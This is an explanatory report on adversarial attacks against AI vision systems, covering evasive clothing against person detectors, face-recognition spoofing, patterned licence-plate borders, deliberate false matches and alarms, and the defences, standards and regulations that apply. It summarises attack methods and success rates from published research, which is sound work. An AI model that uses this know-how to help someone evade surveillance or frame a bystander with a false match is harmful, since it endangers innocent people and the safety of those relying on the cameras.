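Clothes with a random pattern were hardly better than ordinary ones, so the detectors were not simply thrown off by unusual clothing. The average for the designed patterns is 71%, but this includes people the detectors would have missed anyway. Ordinary clothes left 85.8% of people detected and the designed patterns left 29.0%, so the patterns removed

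(85.8 − 29.0) / 85.8 ≈ 66%

of the detections.

Combining the two cameras did not protect the system, because the researchers had designed the clothing to work on both. Running the visible and thermal detectors separately and raising an alert if either finds someone should work better. If their errors were independent, both would miss the person 0.612 × 0.644 ≈ 39% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since the same clothing causes both errors.

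Zhu and colleagues knew how these detectors worked internally, and none was a commercial surveillance product. In simulation, a pattern designed for one of the combined detectors fooled the separate ones only 1% of the time. A pattern designed against several detectors at once fooled four unfamiliar ones 76% to 99% of the time.

Another recent design, *AdvTiles* (2026), hid its wearers more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles in a physical test. Some tests cover much easier conditions. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best with the wearer turned no more than 30 degrees from the camera and 1 to 1.5 metres away, which is closer than a camera on a lamp post would usually be.

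### Staying hidden for a whole crossing

A success rate per image says little about whether somebody can cross a car park unnoticed. Suppose a person is in view for 45 seconds, the system checks one image a second, and the clothing works in 71% of images, independently each time. The chance that the detector misses all 45 is

0.71⁴⁵ ≈ 1 in 5 million.

However, trackers often require several detections in a row before they start to follow somebody, because single detections are often false alarms. If the system requires three, the person's chance of getting across rises to about 45%.

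Neither figure is a forecast. As with altered traffic signs, misses tend to come in runs, so a person may stay hidden much longer than the first calculation suggests. More cameras help the defender. If three cameras each had an independent 45% chance of missing the person, all three would miss them only about 9% of the time.

Dela Cruz and colleagues argue for this reason that tests should report what happens over time and across sensors, not just in single frames.

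The intruder also has to get past any people who are watching. Bold patterns attract attention, so Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on its pattern, a change that takes up to 50 seconds (*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*). They report a success rate above 80% against visible and infrared detection in settings including a street, a lift and a shopping mall. They tested against research detectors and used the ten patterns that had done best in digital tests, so an average pattern would probably do worse.

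Natural-looking patterns are another option, but they are less effective at fooling detectors. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared attacks by average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds people and falls when it makes false detections. Three bold types of patch reduced the average score to between 34 and 44, while two natural-looking types reduced it only to 71 and 73.

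If nobody is watching the screens at a site, an intruder's garish shirt may not draw attention that night. But the camera still records it, and the shirt would be very easy for an investigator to find later with a tool that searches video by description.

### Faces and number plates

Attackers who target face recognition may want to avoid being recognized, which *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) calls dodging, or to be recognized as somebody else, which it calls impersonation.

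*Ghost Attack* (2026) describes a method that can do either. It adapts Pepper's Ghost, a 19th-century stage illusion that uses a reflection to show the audience a second image. The camera records features of another face mixed with the attacker's own. The researchers report high success rates against five open-source face recognition models, and they built a test set of images covering 100 identities. The method also got past software designed to detect masks and photographs, and software designed to detect blends of two faces. It seems better suited to a fixed checkpoint than to a camera above a crowd, because the illusion is created between the face and the camera.

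The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports that a 3D attack on face systems evaded four commercial services that check whether a face is real, as well as two mobile systems and two access control systems. These systems check one cooperative person at close range, so the result does not show that the attack would work on a street camera.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) ran the most detailed recent test on number plates, described in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*. They put a patterned border around one car's plate, leaving the plate itself uncovered, and photographed the car from up to 15 metres away in daylight, at dusk and at night. They targeted fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader whose inner workings they knew. AI assistants wrote all the code, and the attack cost less than $100.

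The border reduced correct readings by 49% overall and by 60% in full sunlight. A second version, meant to make the software read a particular false number, succeeded in 14% of images. That false number differed from the real one by only two characters, so the test does not show that a driver could choose any false number.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy chose not to test the border on commercial plate readers, to avoid enabling real harm. In a public test at the Def Con security conference in August 2026, researcher Bill Swearingen covered a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern he had designed and drove it past a commercial plate reader made by Flock, a large US supplier. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, as TechSpot reported, but this is his own assessment of one car, without a success rate.

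Hiding the plate may not be enough, because Flock's system can track cars without reading their plates (Schneier 2026, *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*). A conspicuous pattern that defeats the plate reader may also make the car easier to recognize.

### False alerts and false matches

An attacker who wants a false match needs much less reliability than one who wants to hide. If a border produces the chosen false number in 14% of images, and the car passes ten cameras that each take one picture, the chance of at least one false record is

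1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 78%,

assuming the pictures are independent. Many of the other cameras would still record the correct number. But one false record might be enough to put another person's car near a crime.

The harm then falls on somebody who did nothing. An ordinary error in the United States had a similar effect. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes a driver whom police stopped because Flock's cameras were set to detect the plate 34 DTM. The driver's plate was 34 10 DTM. An officer said police were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week. Flock replied that its software had correctly found the characters it was given, and stopping the alerts required the Los Angeles police to correct their original report.

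Nobody attacked that system, and the software may well have worked as intended. The driver still suffered the consequences of an entry that only a police department in another state could correct. A victim of a deliberate false match would be worse off, because the record would contain a high-confidence reading of their full plate number and there might be no faulty report to find. It would help to keep the original picture, so that a person could compare the plate and the car with the software's reading, and to require an officer to look at it before stopping anyone.

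Trackers can make a similar mistake. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes an attack that transfers one object's identity to another through movement alone, with no printed pattern. If a system had already marked a person being tracked as a suspect, the attack could transfer that mark to a bystander.

False alarms mostly harm the people who rely on the guards. After 20 in an evening, a guard may take longer to check the next one, or switch the system off. Animals, shadows and faulty cameras also cause false alarms, but an intruder can set them off deliberately just before a break-in.

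### Crowds, darkness and poor pictures

Detectors also miss people who are not trying to hide. In the physical test by Zhu and colleagues, detectors missed 9% to 20% of people in ordinary clothes, compared with at most 0.4% when the researchers put computer models of people into recorded street scenes. The physical test used real cameras and included groups of people and changing light. Any of these could explain the difference, but the researchers did not measure their effects separately.

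Darkness and crowding affect detection of everyone in the picture, and an operator can see both. A pattern designed to fool the detector hides its wearer even in a clear picture, while the detector works normally on everyone else. A thermal camera works well in the dark, but it missed 64% of people wearing clothing designed to evade detection.

Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 types of patch at 3, 6 and 9 metres. The attacks weakened with distance, probably because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Ordinary detection usually gets worse with distance too, so a sharper camera helps against poor image quality but may also make a patch more effective by capturing its pattern in more detail. Brighter light made the patches less effective and the defences more effective, so better lighting helps against both darkness and patches.

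Kalidasu and Ganapathy's border for number plates worked best in full sun. At night with a camera flash it backfired, increasing correct readings by 35%. The border seems to have helped the software find the plate, which reflected the flash brightly and was easy to read once found.

A detector's accuracy on ordinary footage is a poor guide to how well it finds people who are trying to evade it. In the simulation by Zhu and colleagues, all five detectors found nearly everyone in plain clothes and almost nobody in clothing designed to evade detection. In the physical test, the two detectors that missed the fewest people in ordinary clothes also missed the fewest in the designed clothing. The two may be connected, but five detectors are too few to be sure. When Zheng and colleagues attacked 11 widely used detectors, average scores ranged from 5 to 65. Buyers would need a similar test to see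 these differences.

Thys and colleagues sensibly point out that ordinary test pictures are fine for a system that detects when an elderly person falls, because nobody has much reason to attack it, but a burglar alarm needs to be tested with people who are trying to get past it.

### Finding the patch

One defence is to look for the patch and remove it from the image before the detector runs. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, patches reduced the detectors' average score to 31. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77. PAD raised it to 76 but took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video.

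Attackers could get past many of the defences if they knew how those defences worked. PAD held up relatively well, but in the physical test it tended to misidentify people as patches. Several defences also performed poorly against patterns unlike those they had trained on. SAC, for example, scored only 4 against an unfamiliar type of pattern, but 71 after the researchers retrained it on a much wider collection that still did not include that type.

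Adversarial clothing may be harder to defend against than a single patch. Zhu and colleagues tested eight defences, including PAD, and their clothing still succeeded at least 70% of the time.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences use proofs to try to end the contest between attackers and defenders. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes the guarantee as a minimum level of performance against every possible patch within stated limits, including those not yet invented.

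In a simple version, the defender assumes a maximum patch size and makes many copies of the image, each with a different area blacked out. The areas are large enough, and overlap enough, that at least one will completely cover the patch wherever it is. The software then classifies the original image and every copy, and raises a warning if any answers differ.

Suppose a patch-free picture and all its partly blacked-out copies get the answer "person". An attacker then adds a patch. In one copy the blacked-out area covers the whole patch, so whatever the patch's pattern, that copy is identical to the matching copy of the clean picture and still gets the answer "person". If the patch changes the answer for the full picture, the two answers disagree and the warning appears.

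This version guarantees a warning. Stronger versions guarantee the correct answer. *MRCert* (2026) defines the usual measure for them:

certified accuracy = images both correctly classified and certified / all test images.

If software classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and can certify 600 of those, its certified accuracy is 60%. An attack on one of the other images might fail, but this is not guaranteed.

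*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that tests commonly assume a patch covering about 2% of the image. When a person is close to a camera, their clothes alone can fill far more of the image than that. Allowing for larger patches does not solve the problem, because an area large enough to cover a patterned shirt and trousers also covers most of the person, leaving the software little to recognize.

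Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences for object detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, using a known number of patches, as both methods require. With one or two patches, the certified defences scored 68 to 71, compared with 30 to 44 without a defence and 84 to 87 for NutNet. These scores come from tests against one known attack and are not guaranteed minimums. An operator would have to choose between NutNet's higher score, which a new attack might reduce, and a guarantee that covers only some images and patches. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

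A certificate covers one decision by one model. It does not guarantee that the tracker will follow the right person or that the match with a stored face is correct, and it does not protect against errors caused by darkness or a crowd.

### Privacy and public safety

People in a street usually cannot refuse to be recorded and have little control over what happens to the recording. Long and colleagues note that many countries lack effective rules for AI surveillance. Promises about its use can also change. According to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025), Flock insisted that it had no federal contracts, then admitted to a pilot programme with two US federal agencies, and paused its cooperation with federal law enforcement in August 2025. A woman in Iran whom the authorities are looking for because she does not wear a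 headscarf cannot realistically wait for better rules.

Evasive clothing also leaves the camera working for everybody else, unlike other protests, which can stop it from helping to find a stolen car or a missing child. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Brady O'Rourke, in Crystal, Minnesota, regularly blocks a Flock camera's view with a sign on a roof rake, and that other opponents have vandalized cameras.

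The case against evasion is that a pattern that hides a protester can also hide a burglar. Thys and colleagues warned in 2019 that intruders could use their patch to get past security cameras. People inside a building may depend on those cameras and have no say in whether somebody defeats them. A court or a city council can, at least in principle, limit what the police do with a camera network, but a person who evades it decides alone whether that is justified. Long and colleagues present their shirt as a privacy tool, but several of them work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, and the shirt could plausibly have military uses.

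Clothing designed to defeat surveillance cameras may also endanger the wearer. Self-driving cars use similar detectors to avoid pedestrians, so they could be slower to notice someone wearing it. Clothing that works in 71% of images could also leave someone with good reason to fear the police worse off, if it persuades them to go somewhere they would otherwise have avoided.

The privacy argument is much stronger for hiding than for impersonation. People who hide withhold information about themselves, but causing a false match shifts suspicion onto somebody else, who also has a claim to privacy.

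Some places can reduce the conflict by relying less on recognition. A contact switch on a warehouse door detects the door opening, whatever the intruder is wearing, and doesn't record the faces of people walking past.

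## What safety standards and security rules require

Most of the standards and laws for designing, approving and running AI systems treat breakdowns and attacks separately. In automatic emergency braking, for example, sensors detect an obstacle, software calculates that a collision is close, and the car brakes without waiting for the driver. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the rules that apply may depend on whether a breakdown or an attack caused the failure.

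### One missed pedestrian under four standards

| Standard | Cause it covers | What engineers would ask |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A fault | Did a chip, cable or program fail, and did the car detect it? |
| ISO 21448 | A design that works as intended but not well enough | Did low sun or a dark coat defeat a healthy camera? |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | An attack | Could somebody have altered a message, an update or a sensor signal? |
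| ISO/PAS 8800 | A weakness in an AI model | Did the training and test data include pedestrians like this one? |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes all four standards, one of them jointly with the engineering society SAE. They are voluntary, but manufacturers use them to show regulators and customers that a car is acceptably safe.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The sum of the three numbers sets the safety level. A sum of 10 gives D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

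Suppose that failing to brake for a pedestrian rates S3 for severity and E3 for exposure. If most drivers would brake in time themselves, the hazard might rate C2 for controllability, for a sum of 8 and level B. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, it would rate C3, for a sum of 9 and level C. The exposure rating is based on ordinary driving, so it doesn't account for an attacker who chooses where and when the failure happens.

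ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers cars in which nothing has broken. Engineers look for conditions that defeat the sensors or software, then test for long enough to show that the remaining misses are rare. If misses occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

It takes about 3 million hours of testing without a miss to be 95% confident that the system misses less than once in a million hours. If it missed once in a million hours on average, it would have only about a 5% chance of completing that test without a miss. The test doesn't show how the system handles attacks unless someone attacked the cars during it.

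According to ISO, this standard also covers foreseeable misuse, and remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions. It excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec also lists "feature abuse" as an exclusion, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, helps a manufacturer argue that a car's AI poses no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It has been due for revision since February 2026.

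A laser that floods a LiDAR with false pulses breaks nothing, so ISO 26262 does not apply, and ISO 21448 excludes it as a security threat. That leaves ISO/SAE 21434, which aims to protect a vehicle's functions as well as its electronics. A security team can therefore include the laser in its analysis, but may overlook it, because security engineers tend to start from networks, keys and update servers, and the attack uses none of these. The safety engineers know which conditions blind the LiDAR, but may assume that someone else handles deliberate attacks.

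Which standard covers a detection failure can depend on intent, even when the same object causes it. If a pedestrian wears clothing designed to evade surveillance cameras and a car fails to detect them, the failure falls under ISO 21448, because nobody has attacked the car. If somebody puts the same clothing on a dummy to cause a crash, it is an attack, and a different standard applies. The detector needs the same improvement in both cases. ISO 26262 requires companies to keep safety and cybersecurity staff in communication, which should help, but the staff still have to agree on who handles such a case.

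### Rating how hard an attack is

Manufacturers can measure how often a braking computer fails by testing many units and counting customer returns. They have no similar data on how often people will try to blind its sensors, so ISO/SAE 21434 has engineers rate how difficult an attack would be.

One of the standard's methods adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment an attack requires. A higher total means a harder attack. The table applies the standard's example scale to a laser attack on a LiDAR sensor, using invented ratings.

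| Factor | While only researchers can do it | After somebody sells a ready-made device |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 31 | 9 |

A total of 25 or more makes the attack's feasibility "very low", and 13 or less makes it "high". Engineers combine this rating with the harm the attack could cause to get a risk value from 1 to 5. Both columns describe the same car, so a rating from the design stage is useful only if the manufacturer keeps it up to date.

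The standard also offers a simpler method that considers only the attacker's route. It rates attacks over a network as most feasible and attacks that need physical access as least feasible. A patch on a road sign fits this scale badly, because the attacker needs neither a network nor access to the car.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Some security planners go further and multiply three numbers:

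risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticized a formula that the US government was using to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists. In the formula, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm it does. Cox objected that these numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the formula leaves out correlations between them, and that the resulting scores do not show how best to spend a budget.

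Risk can depend heavily on whether attacks coincide with outages. Suppose a control centre's backup is down one day in ten, an attacker strikes one day in ten, and attacks succeed only when the backup is down. Multiplying the two rates gives one successful attack every 100 days on average, but an attacker who waits for the backup to go down succeeds once every ten days.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe a case in which probabilistic risk assessment recommends the wrong defence. Attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack, reducing its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget between them, reducing the death toll of each to 200,000.

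If the attacker knows only these figures, B is the obvious choice. Concentrating on B then gives 60,000 expected deaths and splitting the budget gives 120,000. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and tries A if it won't. The expected deaths become

B only: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

Split: (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 200,000 = 144,000.

Splitting the budget is now better. People who attack AI can often do this sort of research, for example by testing a pattern on a substitute model or a car they have bought.

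A defender's ranking of attacks can also become wrong once attackers know it. If they avoid the top-ranked attacks because they expect strong defences there, those attacks become the least likely. Attackers' ability to respond can also help the defender, because news of a strong defence may deter them, whereas it has no effect on a physical fault such as a worn bearing.

The risk analyst Barry Ezell and colleagues had defended the approach, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell responded to criticism by arguing that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and that analysts cannot consider knowledge they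 do not have.

The criticism is convincing when planners use the product to predict attacks or divide a budget, but weaker when engineers use scores only to decide which of several hundred threats to examine first. In Brown and Cox's example, concentrating on B is correct if research cannot change the attacker's choice. The difficulty ratings in ISO/SAE 21434 also avoid the most doubtful number, the probability that somebody will attack. But engineers need to repeat the ratings after each fix, because blocking the easiest attack may send attackers to the next easiest. Cox's alternative accounts for this by having the defender work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that leaves the least harm.

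### Who must comply and who checks

Governments have imposed some security duties, but as of December 2026 the rules for cars are much further along than those for other AI systems or for satellites.

| Rule | Who must comply | Who checks | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Vehicle manufacturers | Approval authorities, before sale | EU approval is optional for vehicles built for armed forces |
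| EU AI Act, Article 15 (not yet in application) | Providers of high-risk AI | For critical infrastructure, the provider; authorities can inspect later | Exempt if the use is exclusively military, defence or national security |
| EU Space Act (draft) | Space operators | Mainly national authorities | Treatment of dual-use satellites disputed |

UN Regulation 155 has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and must renew it at least every three years. For each type of vehicle, it must assess the risks, protect against them, watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages and tampering with what a sensor measures, for which its example is a magnet near a gearbox sensor rather than a printed pattern in front of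 a camera. Unlike the aviation guidance on failures, the regulation sets no maximum rate for successful attacks.

Regulation 156 covers software updates. If a wireless update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The United States has adopted neither regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own cars, and the federal safety regulator can require a recall if it finds a safety defect.

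Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both faults and attacks. High-risk AI systems must cope with errors and faults, for instance through backups, and must resist attempts to alter their behaviour. The article names data poisoning and adversarial examples. The high-risk categories include safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI controller that keeps conflicting streams of traffic apart would probably qualify, but a model that only forecasts next year's traffic would not.

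These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment adopted in July moved the start date for critical infrastructure and other stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish its work. Authorities will presume that a provider who follows the published standards meets the legal duties those standards cover.

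Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to the braking system. Cars, aircraft and trains have their own approval laws, and the AI Act only requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it adds AI rules under those laws. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct application. The Commission can also limit the Act in other sectors whose own laws have similar requirements. The law may therefore not directly require a robotaxi's pedestrian detector to resist adversarial examples, even though a mistake could kill somebody.

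Self-assessment is a weak way to check whether critical infrastructure can resist attack. A provider can count faults in its own system fairly well, but its staff may not search for weaknesses as hard as an outside attacker would.

Satellites have less protection in EU law. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers many operators of ground stations. In June 2025 the Commission proposed a Space Act that would set common rules on safety, resilience and sustainability, but it is still a draft. The Council of the EU's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), a progress report from May, lists unresolved disputes over the law's scope, dual-use activities and overlap with national procedures. Negotiators had left the cybersecurity provisions unchanged while they waited for a wider EU reform of incident reporting.

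In November, a European Parliament committee backed the proposed EU Space Act by 72 votes to one (*MEPs back EU 'Space Act' as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, The Brussels Times, 2026). But EU governments have since rejected a third rewrite of the law (*EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act*, SatNews, 2026).

The rules for dual-use satellites, which serve both civilian and military customers, are disputed. The EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, wants them to meet the same technical requirements as civilian satellites because they are just as vulnerable, according to Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act*. National autonomy over military space systems was also unresolved in May, as de Selding reports in *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back*. A broad exemption for dual-use satellites would leave their civilian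 customers relying on systems outside the rules. Civilian and military uses can be hard to separate, as with KA-SAT, which had both household and government customers.

### US guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as traffic signals and water pumps. The main US guidance on adding AI to these computers is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries.

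The guidance says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. It also recommends that operators set performance thresholds below which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control.

Returning to conventional automation can help after either a fault or an attack, if somebody notices the problem. Human approval suits a new signal-timing plan better than a braking system, which can't wait for it. The San Francisco power cut showed that people can become the bottleneck when many machines need help at once.

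CISA also recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. An intruder who takes over the AI then has no permanent connection to the equipment, but could still copy the data, as Israel reportedly did with Tehran's traffic cameras.

The guidance acknowledges that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that current AI standards mostly concern ordinary information technology. The guidance is voluntary, so it does not assign any authority to check whether operators follow it.

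### When a patch needs a new approval

A safety approval depends on tests of particular software, and a security patch changes that software. If someone discovers a weakness in a vehicle's braking computer, the manufacturer might write a patch in two days but need another 30 to repeat the safety tests. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer must work out whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority may have to extend the approval before the manufacturer can release the update.

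Let h be the chance each day that somebody exploits the weakness. The chance that this happens during the 30 days of testing is

1 − (1 − h)³⁰.

If h is 1 in 1,000, the chance of an attack during the wait is about 3%. If the untested patch has a 1% chance of containing an equally harmful fault, releasing it at once is safer. If h is 1 in 10,000, the chance of an attack falls to 0.3%, and waiting is safer. The manufacturer can estimate the 1% from earlier updates, but it has no comparable record for h. Releasing the patch can also raise h for cars that have not yet installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new software to find the weakness.

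Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by keeping the car's internet connection separate from its brakes, so that a patch to the modem doesn't change the approved braking software. An operator can also switch off the vulnerable connection or restrict where the cars drive until the tests are complete.

Fixing an AI model is harder. If engineers retrain a pedestrian detector to resist a new adversarial patch, its output may change for any image, so they also have to retest it on images without patches.

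Authentication can also conflict with safety in cars, as it did with Poland's train radios. If electrical noise corrupts the authentication code on a braking command and the brakes reject the command, the car may hit a pedestrian. Sending the command several times in quick succession protects against occasional noise, but not against an intruder who blocks every copy.

### Analysing faults and attacks together

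Some methods analyse accidental and deliberate causes together. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, starts with an unsafe action, such as "the car does not brake when a pedestrian is ahead". Engineers then work backwards to its possible causes. In versions of STPA extended to security, they list a loose cable, low sun and a laser together. The method does not need a probability for each cause, so engineers do not have to guess how likely an attack is.

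An attack-fault tree shows how causes combine. Engineers multiply the probabilities of independent faults that must all happen together. For attacks, they can add up the attacker's costs when every step is necessary, and take the lowest cost when the attacker can choose between steps.

Suppose the car misses a pedestrian only if both its camera and its LiDAR fail to detect them. Fooling the camera takes an attacker 5 days of work, flooding the LiDAR takes 20, and making one object that deceives both takes 40. An analysis of attacks alone gives

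min(5 + 20, 40) = 25 days.

In an analysis of faults alone, low sun can dazzle the camera, but the LiDAR serves as a backup. The combined tree contains an easier route, taking 20 days of work, in which the attacker waits for low sun and floods only the LiDAR. The engineers could have the car slow down whenever the sun dazzles its camera. That would also make an ordinary LiDAR fault at sunset less dangerous, but it would not protect against an attacker who fooled the camera at noon.
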